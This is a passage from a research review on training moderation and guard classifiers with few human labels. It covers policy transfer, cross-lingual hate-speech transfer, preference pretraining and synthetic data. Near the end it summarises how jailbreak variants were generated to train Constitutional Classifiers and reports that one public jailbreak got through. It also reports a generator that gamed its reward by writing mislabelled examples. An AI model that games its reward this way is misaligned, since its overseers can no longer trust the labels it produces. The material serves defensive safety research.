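Another of their experiments suggests that the source of the labels can matter as much as the topic. When they removed all data about hate and offensive language but kept the other private tasks, the model scored 0.729 on the private hate policy, slightly better than the 0.700 of the model trained on public hate labels but no private data. The model may have learned something about the company's texts and standards from its labels on violence or sexual content, but with only 1,000 test examples, the gap could be due to chance.

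Across 38 English tasks that were not in the training data, STAND-Guard averaged an F1 of 0.577, up from 0.400 for plain Mistral-7B, but it did worse than the plain model on seven of the tasks. Wang and colleagues also estimated how similar each task was to the training tasks, based on which kinds of harm they shared, but these estimates don't predict the gains well. The threat-detection tasks in Jigsaw and Civil Comments both had an estimated similarity of 0.39, yet F1 rose from 0.006 to 0.300 on Jigsaw and fell from 0.454 to 0.163 on Civil Comments.

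The proportion of violations may explain the difference. In most of STAND-Guard's training tasks, fewer than 10% of examples broke the policy, which would train a model to flag few examples. Threats made up 0.3% of the Jigsaw test set but half of the Civil Comments test set, where a model that flags few examples misses many threats.

Transfer is also harder when the new policy contradicts the old one. Sreedhar and colleagues tested their models on two sets of custom policies, DynaGuard and CoSA, without training on either. DynaGuard includes bans on giving financial or tax advice. CoSA includes settings where ordinary safety rules don't apply, such as games that allow slurs or legal work that involves graphic descriptions.

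| Model | DynaGuard F1 | CoSA F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.746 | 0.822 |
| Fine-tuned on WildGuardMix labels | 0.871 | 0.818 |
| Fine-tuned on labels with explanations | 0.876 | 0.882 |
| Same, with only 500 examples | 0.870 | 0.860 |

Training on labels alone greatly improved the score on DynaGuard but not on CoSA, where the score rose only when the model also learned to reason about the policy before answering. Training on 500 examples with explanations transferred almost as well as training on the full set (last row). If that holds more generally, an earlier stage could need hundreds of labels instead of 10,500 and save at least as many as it used on the first new policy.

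*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports a more extreme failure in image guard models trained on one of five policy levels and tested on all five. After ordinary fine-tuning on the first level, a model classified every image as safe and scored 0% on the other four. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers instead of training it to copy them, generalised better from the same data.

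### Turning every policy into a yes/no question

If training on one policy can help with another, training on many should help more, but the policies' categories rarely match. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes merging nine datasets under a single list of 15 unsafe categories. Translating the old labels directly into the new categories introduced mismatches and noise, so the team had to relabel the whole collection, using several language models and asking people to settle disputes.

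Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, avoid merging the categories. The team, at Mistral AI, converts each label into the answer to a question, such as "Does this content promote violence?" The model reads the question and the text and gives one score to "yes" and another to "no". These become a probability of violation:

s = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

Here z_yes and z_no are the two scores. The same model can now train on datasets with different categories, because each dataset has its own questions.

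This also gets more training out of each label. Someone who marks a post as violent but not sexual has answered two questions, so the same post can appear once with "yes" and once with "no". The model then has to use the question, because judging only whether the post is harmful would give the same answer both times. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) describes a similar conversion of four moderation datasets, with one to nine pairs per text. In one of the four, any category the annotators didn't list counts as a "no", which is wrong when they missed a category that applied.

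Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters and trained on 54.1 million such samples, of which 45.2 million came from public text datasets. To test transfer, Calvi and colleagues wrote a separate policy with 52 detailed categories, whose names and boundaries differ from those in the training data. They generated test examples with language models and compared three versions of the model:

| Safety training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
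|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Public datasets | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1% |
| Public datasets and generated examples | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4% |

The untrained model in the first row never flagged anything, so it is as unhelpful a baseline as the zero for Llama2-7b. It was still right 37.8% of the time, so the other 62.2% of the examples must be violations. Flagging every example would give an F1 of 76.7%, well above the 61.1% in the second row from training on public data. Training on public policies made the model's flags reliable, but at the standard threshold it missed more than half of the violations.

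The generated examples helped much more. Language models made them by rewriting harmless texts so that each violated one category but not a closely related one. Some of the gain may come from familiarity, because the same models wrote the test examples used for the table. On a separate test set written by different models, the finished Shieldstral still had an F1 of 91.3%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is nearly seven times larger and reasons before it answers, scored 94.1%.

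Training for flexibility slightly reduced performance on a familiar policy. On NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 dataset, adding the generated examples lowered F1 from 88.5% to 87.1%. Calvi and colleagues recovered most of the loss by blending the weights of three models: one trained with the generated examples, one trained without them, and a general instruction-following model. The blend scored 88.0% on Aegis 2.0 and raised F1 on the new policy from 84.4% to 88.7%.

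## Can English labels stand in for labels in other languages?

English labels can replace roughly the first 100 to 200 labels in another language, but few after that. In the main experiment, training on English hate speech first helped a great deal when there were 10 labels in the target language and hardly at all when there were 2,000. On tests unlike the training data, the benefit continued at larger numbers of target-language labels.

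### Five languages, with and without English

In *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages* (2022), Röttger, Nozza and colleagues varied both stages. They started from XLM-T, a multilingual encoder with extra pretraining on 198 million tweets. They first trained some copies, but not others, on 20,000 English examples from DynaHate, the Founta tweets, or a set of YouTube, Twitter and Reddit comments. They then trained every copy on between 10 and 2,000 tweets in one of five other languages. They also trained a monolingual encoder for each language, and repeated everything with ten random samples, for a total of 3,000 models.

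These are the macro F1 scores on held-out tweets from the same dataset. The ranges cover the three English datasets.

| Language (tweets in dataset, share hateful) | 10 labels: monolingual | Multilingual | English first | 2,000 labels: monolingual | Multilingual | English first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish (4,950, 41.5%) | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.56–0.63 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.79–0.82 |
| Portuguese (5,670, 31.5%) | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.62–0.66 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71–0.73 |
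| Hindi (4,594, 12.3%) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50–0.55 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59–0.60 |
| Arabic (3,353, 22.5%) | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.54–0.61 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69–0.70 |
| Italian (8,100, 41.8%) | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.64–0.68 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.76–0.77 |

With 10 labels, every model that started with English training beat both alternatives in all five languages. With 2,000 labels, the monolingual model was best or tied for best in all five.

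### How many Spanish labels is the English stage worth?

As an example, the table compares the multilingual model's Spanish scores with and without DynaHate, the English dataset that helped most in Spanish. The fourth column gives the number of Spanish labels, estimated by interpolation, that the model without DynaHate needed to match the model with it.

| Spanish labels | Without English | With English | Labels needed without English | Label multiplier |
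|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 120 | 12 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 150 | 8 |
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 200 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 240 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 350 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 700 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 2,000 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 0.81 | 0.82 | Not reached | – |

The multiplier falls quickly, but the number of labels saved stays between about 110 and 150 from 10 Spanish labels to 200. Over that range, the English stage acts like a roughly fixed number of extra Spanish labels. The last few rows are much less reliable because the curves are nearly flat there.

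Röttger and colleagues also fitted a line to each model's scores, F = β₀ + β₁ ln N, where N is the number of target-language labels. For Spanish, β₀ and β₁ are 0.2107 and 0.0856 without English, and 0.5543 and 0.0363 with DynaHate. Setting the two lines equal gives the number of labels, n̂, that the model without English needs to match one with English and n labels:

n̂ = e^((0.5543 − 0.2107)/0.0856) × n^(0.0363/0.0856) ≈ 55 n^0.42

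The multiplier is n̂/n, or about 15 at 10 labels, 4 at 100 and 1 at 1,000. (The coefficients printed for the other languages don't fit their scores, apparently because the rows are mislabelled.)

With 10 labels and the best English dataset for each language, the same reading of the curves gives a saving of about 140 labels in Arabic, 155 in Italian and 180 in Portuguese. The saving in Hindi is about 700, because the multilingual model without the English data scored 0.47 with up to 300 labels, the same as a program that flags nothing. Few of the Hindi tweets are hateful, so a sample of 300 contains only about 37 hateful ones.

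At these rates, it takes more than 100 English labels to replace one Spanish label. The English labels are still worth using if a team can download them for free. The number needed may also be lower, since the experiment never tried fewer than 20,000 English labels.

Röttger and colleagues used 500 more labelled tweets in each language (300 in Arabic) to choose the best point in training, so the "10-label" models depended on more than 10 labels. The models without English also had very little training. Five passes through ten labels in batches of 16 allow only five updates to the weights, while the English stage made 3,750. Some of the saving credited to English labels may therefore come from extra training of any kind.

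Goldzycher, Preisig and colleagues (2023) tested a similar approach in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection*. They reproduced the original results, with scores about two points lower on average, and then tried a first stage with no hate-speech labels. In that stage, the model learned natural language inference, which is deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They kept this format for the later stage by pairing each post with the sentence "This text is hate speech."

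The inference stage improved the multilingual model in almost every case, so part of the benefit of a first stage does not come from hate speech data. But training first on English hate speech helped more in every setting. Using both stages brought a minor improvement with 0 or 20 target-language labels and none with more.

### The two stages replace each other

Röttger and colleagues didn't test any model without labels in the target language, so the two-by-two test uses 10 labels as the low setting and 2,000 as the high one. For Spanish with DynaHate, the interaction is 0.82 − 0.63 − 0.81 + 0.41 = −0.21. It is −0.23 in Portuguese, −0.20 in Italian, −0.12 in Arabic and −0.01 in Hindi.

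The Spanish results show no synergy on other scales either. The English stage removes 37% of the gap to a perfect score with 10 Spanish labels and 5% with 2,000, and the interaction is also negative in log-odds. Hindi shows a small positive interaction, +0.04, if 200 labels count as the high setting, because the first 200 Hindi labels improved only the model that had trained on English.

Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025), in *Data-Efficient Hate Speech Detection via Cross-Lingual Nearest Neighbor Retrieval*, repeated the comparison in eight languages, adding French, German and Turkish. They also tried a more selective use of foreign labels. From a pool of about 266,000 labelled examples, two thirds of them English, they retrieved the ones closest in meaning to the target-language examples and trained on both together. These are the average macro F1 scores over the eight languages:

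| Training data | 20 target labels | 2,000 target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Target labels only | 0.498 | 0.710 |
| With 200 retrieved examples | 0.604 | 0.727 |
| With 2,000 retrieved examples | 0.621 | 0.724 |
| After 20,000 English examples | 0.621 | 0.712 |

The English stage added 0.123 with 20 target labels and 0.002 with 2,000, so the interaction is again clearly negative. With 20 target labels, 200 well-chosen English examples gave 86% of the gain from the full English stage, and 2,000 such examples gave all of it. Most of the 20,000 English labels therefore seem redundant for any one language. Retrieval still requires those labels, though, because someone has to label the whole pool before a program can search it.

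### Tests unlike the training data

Röttger and colleagues also tested their models on Multilingual HateCheck, a set of about 3,000 short test cases in each language. The cases cover different kinds of hate against seven groups, along with harmless statements that are easy to mistake for hate. None of the models was trained on these cases.

| Language | Without English: 10 labels | 2,000 labels | DynaHate first: 10 labels | 2,000 labels |
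|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Portuguese | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Hindi | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Arabic | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Italian | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The label multiplier had no measurable upper limit in this experiment, because the Spanish model trained on DynaHate and 10 Spanish labels scored far above the one trained on 2,000 Spanish labels and no English.

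But the kind of English data matters a lot. DynaHate's deliberately tricky examples resemble HateCheck's difficult cases more than ordinary tweets do. After training on the Founta tweets, the Spanish model scored 0.59 with 10 Spanish labels and 0.64 with 2,000, barely above the 0.63 of the model trained without English data.

In Hindi and Arabic, training on more target-language labels made the models worse on these tests, until they flagged almost nothing. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to narrow training data. The Hindi tweets came from trending hashtags about Covid and Indian politics, and the Arabic ones from keywords related to hatred between Islamic sects. Training on more of these tweets can improve a model's results on held-out tweets from the same source while making it worse at recognising other kinds of hate, so testing only on held-out tweets would not have revealed the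 problem.

### Why English labels are only a partial substitute

What counts as hate depends partly on local rules. Röttger and colleagues note that the United Arab Emirates does not treat sexual orientation as a protected characteristic, so English labels for attacks on gay people could be wrong under a policy based on Emirati law. They also cite work by Debora Nozza showing that a model trained in one language can't account for another language's taboo expressions. *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task* (2026) also points to differences in how openly people express hatred.

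In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) give the most detailed evidence. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B separately on 14 languages, using about 9,000 examples per language where that many were available, and tested every model on every language. The English model scored 0.78 on French, 0.74 on Spanish and 0.69 on German, while the models trained on those languages scored 0.94, 0.90 and 0.90 respectively.

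Detection of explicit hate transferred best. The Spanish model recognised Chinese posts with overt misogynistic insults but missed one that used the story of a Tang emperor's ruin to disparage women. A Korean model did much better on posts of this kind. Bokaei and colleagues suspect that shared culture helps, but they based this on reading examples and did not measure it. Of the factors they measured, similarity between languages predicted transfer best, with a rank correlation of 0.46.

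English is not always the best source. A model trained on Urdu scored 0.85 on Hindi, the same as one trained on 4,171 Hindi examples. Adding languages indiscriminately can lower performance. Training on all 14 languages lowered the Persian score from 0.80 to 0.64, while training on Persian with Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian raised it to 0.83. The team chose that group after looking at transfer scores on the same test sets, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated.

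When a classifier trained on English labels does worse in another language, some of the drop can come from the change of dataset rather than the change of language. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, trained a multilingual BERT on OLID, the English tweets used in OffensEval, and tested it on a separate dataset in three languages. Its macro F1 fell from 0.795 on OLID to 0.431 on the new English posts, 0.366 on the French and 0.254 on the Arabic. They attribute 0.364 of the drop to the change of dataset, and a further 0.065 for French and 0.177 for Arabic to the change of language.

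The exact split is doubtful because macro F1 depends on the share of offensive posts, which in the new dataset is 88% for English but only 73% for Arabic. A program that flagged every post would have beaten the model in all three languages. Still, the large drop within English shows how much the definition of an offence and the choice of posts matter. Ren and colleagues also compared the English-trained model with one that started without that training, at 50, 200 and 500 new labels. The English-trained model generally did better when labels were few, as in the 2022 experiment.

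### Training a model to adapt quickly

Awal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, tried to make the first stage itself better preparation for a new language. Ordinary fine-tuning looks for weights that work well on the training languages. Their method, HateMAML, looks for weights that work well after a small amount of further training. It repeats three steps:

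1. Take a copy of the model and update it once on 32 labelled posts.
2. Test the updated copy on 32 other posts from the same source and 32 that stand in for an unfamiliar language or dataset.
3. Change the original model's weights so that the updated copy would have done better on both tests.

In symbols, with θ for the original weights and θ′ for the copy's:

θ′ = θ − α∇L_S(θ)

θ ← θ − β∇[L_Q(θ′) + L_Q′(θ′)]

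L_S is the loss on the first set of posts, L_Q and L_Q′ are the losses on the two test sets, and α and β control the size of the updates. In practice, the second update sums the losses from several such tasks.

Without any target-language labels, HateMAML averaged 0.622 over six languages, compared with 0.540 for ordinary training on English. This gap overstates the benefit of HateMAML's design, because HateMAML also used labels in a second language that wasn't the target. An earlier meta-learning method that also used the second language averaged 0.604, so the design seems to have added about 0.02.

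Another experiment trained models on English, Spanish, Italian, Danish and German, then tested them on Arabic, Greek, Turkish and Hindi. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 labels per training language did not help ordinary fine-tuning of multilingual BERT, whose average score on the four new languages went from 0.516 to 0.503. With HateMAML, a method designed for transfer, the average rose slightly, from 0.519 to 0.539.

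Awal and colleagues did not test adaptation with tens or hundreds of target-language labels, so their results give no label multiplier. The closest evidence comes from training chatbots on people's preferences between answers. In *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026), meta-learning beat ordinary methods with 4,000 or 8,000 target-language examples, but in many cases its lead was smaller with 40,000.

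### Relying on a multilingual embedding

Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) rely almost entirely on general pretraining for transfer between languages in *LIONGUARD 2*, the successor to the Singlish moderation model described earlier. They train only a small classifier, with 0.85 million parameters, on embeddings from a frozen multilingual OpenAI model. Language models labelled the 26,207 training texts, after the team checked which models agreed best with six human annotators.

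Training on Singaporean comments alone gave an average F1 of 0.803, training on public English datasets alone gave 0.453, and training on both gave 0.815. Adding English data to local data raised F1 by only 0.012. The final training set has more than five times as many local comments as public English texts. If the comparison used the same proportions, the larger amount of local data explains some of the gap between 0.803 and 0.453.

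LionGuard 2's training data contains almost no text purely in Chinese, Malay or Tamil, only words from those languages mixed into Singlish. It still scored 0.784 and 0.878 on the Chinese and Malay versions of a local benchmark (two of the paper's tables are inconsistent about which score belongs to which language) and 0.666 on the Tamil version. Much of this performance depended on the choice of embedding. With Cohere's embedding, one of the alternatives, the Tamil score was 0.038.

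Tan and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini translate local comments into Malay and Tamil for training, but this lowered F1. After reading the translations, they suspect that GPT-4o-mini either removed the toxicity or misunderstood the context.

Recent multilingual guard models depend heavily on translation. *CREST* (2025) describes a guard model meant to cover 100 languages after training on safety data translated into 13 of them, chosen to represent clusters of similar languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) also describes training on translated English data, and its external multilingual benchmark consists of translated English prompts. There seems to be no published learning curve showing how much a 2026 guard model gains from labels in the target language. A translated benchmark can't fill that gap, because it tests for harmful requests that were first written in English.

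## Can scraped or machine-made labels serve as the first stage?

Scraped labels can serve as a first stage for preference models, which are closely related to safety classifiers. They help most when the model is large and human labels are few, but their effect on safety judgements is small and sometimes negative. Developers can train a strong safety classifier on machine-made labels without anyone labelling the examples one by one, but they usually put these labels in the fine-tuning set. There seems to be no published test of whether a moderation model learns more from them in a separate first stage.

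### Preference models

A preference model scores an answer to a prompt by how much people would like it, and AI companies use these scores to train chatbots. The training data consist of pairs of answers, with a record of which one someone preferred. If the model gives the answers scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

P is the difference between two scores, passed through the function that turns a safety classifier's score into a probability. Scores of 2.0 and 0.8 differ by 1.2, so P ≈ 0.77. The training penalty is again −log P.

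Preferences are attractive for a first stage because websites have already collected millions of them. Preference modeling also overlaps with safety classification, since people comparing answers often reject the harmful one. But a safety classifier has to judge a single text against written rules, while a preference model is trained only on the difference between two answers' scores. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, so the model has no natural threshold. It will rank two answers to a request for help with a bank robbery even if both break the policy, or if neither does.

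### Votes and reverted vandalism

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested such a stage, which they call preference model pretraining. It comes between general pretraining and fine-tuning on a small set of human preferences. They took the pairs from three public sources:

| Source | Training pairs | Which text counts as better |
|---|---|---|
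| Stack Exchange (question-and-answer sites) | 5.8 million | The answer with more votes, with a bonus if the asker accepted it |
| Wikipedia | 1.4 million | The version of a passage after an editor undid suspected vandalism |
| Reddit | 1.1 million | The comment with more upvotes |

A Stack Exchange answer's score was log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded, plus 1 if the asker had accepted it, so nobody had to label anything for the experiment. An accepted answer with 7 upvotes scored 4, and an unaccepted one with a single upvote scored 1.

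Askell and colleagues trained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on this mixture. They then fine-tuned them on seven tasks: choosing the better of two summaries, choosing the most sensible continuation of a story, and five tests of ethical judgement. They compared each model with one of the same size trained without the preference stage.

With 500 fine-tuning pairs, the first stage significantly improved average accuracy for models with more than about 1 billion parameters, but smaller models did not appear to benefit. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less. Askell and colleagues show these gains only as curves, so any label multiplier estimated from them would be rough at best. The lack of apparent benefit for smaller models matters for moderation because some current guard models, such as GLiGuard, have fewer than 1 billion parameters.

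None of the seven tasks was moderation. The closest was judging whether someone's behaviour was morally acceptable, without a written policy. The comparison also shares a weakness with the Llama Guard experiment. One pass over 500 pairs in batches of 32 gives only about 16 weight updates, and the learning rate was a hundredth of that used in general pretraining. A model that had never produced preference scores had little chance to learn how, so some of the gain probably came from general practice at scoring.

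### Turning rankings into good and bad

The scraped data worked better after a small change. Askell and colleagues replaced each ranked pair, A above B, with two new pairs:

- "GOOD: A" above "BAD: A"
- "BAD: B" above "GOOD: B"

With 500 fine-tuning pairs, models pretrained on these binarised pairs were 5 percentage points more accurate on average than models pretrained on the original rankings. With 5,000 pairs the advantage was 2 points.

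They attribute this to a ranking being too specific. Pretraining on votes teaches the model to rank texts by popularity, but the fine-tuning task may order the same texts quite differently, so the model first has to unlearn the old ranking. It has less to unlearn if pretraining only divides texts into good and bad.

They tested this idea with 676 meaningless two-letter symbols in a random order. Some models first learned the order scrambled by 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps. Another first learned only which symbols belonged in the top half. All then trained on the correct order. The more scrambled the first order was, the more examples the model needed, and beyond some point it did worse than a model with no first stage. The model that first learned only the two halves did about as well as one that first learned a moderately scrambled order.

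This supports the explanation, but longer training could also have caused the result of the main comparison. Binarising doubles the number of pairs, and each model made one pass through its data, so the models given binarised pairs trained for longer.

Binarising also brings preference training much closer to safety classification. The two halves of a binarised pair contain the same text and differ only in the verdict, so the formula becomes

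P(A is good) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(GOOD: A) − r(BAD: A))))

That is what an ordinary classifier outputs, so the first-stage version that transferred best was in effect a classifier of good and bad text, trained on scraped labels.

### Preferences alone were not enough

Askell and colleagues also separated the effect of the labels from the effect of the extra text. During the preference stage, their models normally trained on two penalties at once, one for ranking a pair wrongly and one for failing to predict the words of the better text. The team then tried each penalty alone:

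| First stage | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Predicting the better text only | About the same as no first stage |
| Ranking pairs only | Better with few examples, worse than no first stage with more |
| Both | Better throughout |

The first row differs from the result for BERT, which improved after training to predict the text of ordinary forum posts. Askell and colleagues' models had already trained on 400 billion tokens, mostly web text, so they probably learned little from more of it.

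The second row points to a risk of training on scraped or machine-made labels. Askell and colleagues suspect that a model trained only to rank texts learns shortcuts, such as favouring longer ones, and that also predicting the words forces it to keep more useful features. Ranking and word prediction together helped more than either alone, which resembles synergy. But both belong to the same stage, so the result doesn't show that the first stage and fine-tuning reinforce each other.

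### From popular answers to harmless ones

Anthropic soon used the method for safety. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked paid workers to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies and, at each turn, pick the more harmful of two replies. The first round produced 42,000 of these comparisons and another 44,000 in which other workers picked the more helpful reply. The team put its language models through the preference stage, then fine-tuned them on these comparisons. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the data doubled. Because the preference stage was a standard part of the training, these results don't show how much it contributed.

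Another of their findings is a reason to doubt that votes prepare a model well for safety. Preference models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. For example, a thorough answer about robbing a bank is both more helpful and more harmful than a refusal. Votes on Stack Exchange mostly reward helpful answers, so a model trained on them may start out ranking harmful answers above refusals.

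The main recent test at scale includes safety benchmarks. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, then fine-tuned them on one of three preference datasets. They did the same with models that had skipped the first stage. The table gives the average of four safety scores, each the percentage of pairs in which the model preferred the right answer:

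| Fine-tuning pairs | 7 billion parameters: without | With first stage | 72 billion: without | With first stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 88.4 | 90.4 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| 100,000 | 89.2 | 89.0 | 90.0 | 89.6 |
| 800,000 | 86.3 | 87.8 | 87.0 | 86.6 |

The first stage helped both models most with 7,000 pairs, as expected if it partly replaces labels. But the results don't form a learning curve, because the three datasets differ in content as well as size. Without the first stage, both models scored lowest on safety after training on the largest set. Most of the differences are also small, and one of the four scores was above 96% in every case, leaving little room for improvement. Some other skills improved much more. With 7,000 pairs, the smaller model's score for recognising flawed answers that look good rose from 78.9 to 86.6.

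These scores include a statistical correction for answer length and formatting. Without this correction, the smaller model's safety gain with 7,000 pairs is 4.2 points instead of 2.1. About half of the uncorrected gain therefore seems to come from reducing the model's reliance on superficial style, a reliance that 7,000 labels alone did not remove.

During the first stage, the models got better at judging harmful requests and then levelled off, but late in the stage they got worse at judging harmless requests that look harmful. Wang and colleagues think the models became too cautious, for example about weapons in video games. A guard model with this fault would block innocent users.

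The source of the votes also made a large difference. Wang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites and tested it without fine-tuning. On a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, it scored 76.7 after training on Stack Exchange, 66.1 on Quora and 59.5 on Reddit. Training only on Stack Exchange's mathematics section still gave 75.0. The quality of a site's voting apparently matters more than whether its subject resembles the target task.

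### Turning written rules into training examples

A developer can also have a language model label existing text. *X-Guard* (2025), which presents a multilingual guard model, describes labeling each of about 100,000 items unsafe if at least two of several automated judges flagged it. Zaratiana and colleagues trained GLiGuard on texts that people had judged safe or unsafe, and had GPT-4.1 assign each unsafe text to one of 14 harm categories.

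Alternatively, the developer chooses the label first and has a model write a text to match. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, are the best-known example. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the process:

1. People write a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless categories. For chemical weapons, the harmful ones include acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include explaining high-school chemistry.
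2. A language model without training to refuse writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals.
3. Automated tools vary the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.
4. A language model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and invents new ones.
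5. The team adds ordinary harmless requests to reduce false alarms.
6. The team fine-tunes a Claude model on the whole collection.

Each text gets its label from the category used to generate it, so nobody has to read each example. The list includes harmless categories so that the model learns where the boundary lies. Anthropic's shorter account, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives an example policy that allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. If the policy changes, the team can edit the list and generate a new training set.

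The output classifier scores an answer after every token, so it can stop the answer partway through. Its training loss also includes a term for predicting the text itself, the same addition that made preference pretraining work for Askell and colleagues.

The classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4% and increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier prototype had refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Synthetic attacks are an incomplete test, and in a later public trial one participant found a jailbreak that worked on all eight forbidden questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses probes.

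### Amount and variety of synthetic data

Sharma and colleagues varied the size of the classifier, the amount of synthetic data and the number of ways of rewriting it. The share of attacks caught at a fixed rate of false alarms generally rose with all three. New kinds of rewriting helped even though the experiment on variety used only a quarter of the training tokens. The test included 5,681 attempts based on techniques absent from the training data, which makes it less likely that the classifiers had only learned to recognise particular tricks.

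The team also warns that poor examples of attacks can make a classifier worse, and recommends keeping only attacks that get a harmful answer from an unprotected model. They note that they did not test all of this advice in controlled experiments.

These learning curves don't show how many human labels each synthetic example replaces, because the team varied only the number of synthetic examples and not the number of human labels. The process also relies on earlier human judgements, since the Claude models had already been trained extensively on human feedback.

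An older experiment does compare the two kinds of label. Wullach, Adler and Minkov (2021), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, worked with five hate-speech datasets of 6,000 to 53,000 examples. For each dataset, they trained one copy of GPT-2 to write hateful posts like those in the data and another to write harmless ones. A classifier trained on the human labels then discarded about two thirds of the supposedly hateful posts because they did not seem hateful enough. The team added the rest to the original training set, with an equal number of harmless posts. The alternative was to add all the human-labelled examples from the other four datasets. These are the average relative changes in F1:

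| Added to the original labels | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 80,000 human labels from other datasets (40,000 in one case) | +7.0% | +5.2% | −0.7% |
| 10,000 generated examples | +8.1% | +7.0% | +1.1% |
| 80,000 generated examples | +11.3% | +11.4% | +2.8% |
| 240,000 generated examples | +10.1% | +13.2% | +3.1% |

On average, 10,000 generated examples helped more than as many as 80,000 human labels made under other definitions of hate. The generated posts had the advantage of imitating the target dataset, and they were evenly split between hateful and harmless, while the human datasets were 11% to 40% hateful. Nearly all of the improvement was in recall, so some of it may come from the model flagging more posts, which a lower threshold would also achieve. Wullach and colleagues needed thousands of human labels to train the generators, so their method extends an existing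 set of labels, and their results don't show what to do with only 100.

### First stage or mixture?

Most developers of moderation classifiers mix their data sources in one training set instead of training on them in stages. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the games company Roblox combined public safety datasets and generated examples in one fine-tuning set of more than 384,000 examples. If a team mixes 100 human labels with 10,000 generated examples, the human labels make up 1% of the data, and only about a quarter of 32-example batches contain any. Errors in the generated labels could easily outweigh them. Training on the human labels last gives them more influence, but also makes it easier to overfit to those 100 examples. A team could also mix the data and count each human label several times.

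Some teams train in stages but use synthetic data in the last stage as well as the first. *Backprompting* (2025) describes a model that detects health advice in chatbot answers. Its first stage mixes public datasets with synthetic examples based on harmless text, to teach the model to ignore irrelevant input. Its second stage uses only synthetic data, based on examples that break the rule.

Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, also put synthetic data last. They trained a 300-million-parameter classifier on public safety datasets, including ToxicChat, and then on 10,000 generated examples chosen to be difficult. F1 rose by 0.02 to 0.035 on three test sets but fell from 0.686 to 0.572 on ToxicChat. AUPRC on ToxicChat rose from 0.737 to 0.783, so the classifier had become better at ranking prompts,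 but its threshold no longer suited ToxicChat. Finishing with a few human labels from the target policy might have corrected the threshold, which is an argument for using synthetic data first.

The same team found that machine-made labels can be systematically wrong. They rewarded the generator for examples where the classifier disagreed with the label. The generator soon began to create these disagreements by writing unsafe text where it should have written safe text, and vice versa, which made the labels false.

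The closest comparison on hate speech used human labels from other languages. In multilingual experiments by Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser, mixing 2,000 well-chosen examples from those languages into the fine-tuning data worked at least as well as training on English first. The two methods differed in how much data they used and how it was selected, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of training order.

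Researchers in computer vision have more directly compared training on synthetic images first with mixing them with real ones, because they can generate street scenes with perfect labels. *How much real data do we actually need* (2019) describes trying both methods with as little as 2.5% of the real images. *Reducing the Amount of Real World Data for Object Detector Training* (2022) reports no significant difference between the two, contrary to an earlier study. The 2022 experiment used one real dataset and one type of detector. The order of training could matter more in moderation, where synthetic labels can be wrong because a language model asked for a borderline threat can produce something harmless.

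## How few labels are enough when the starting model is strong?

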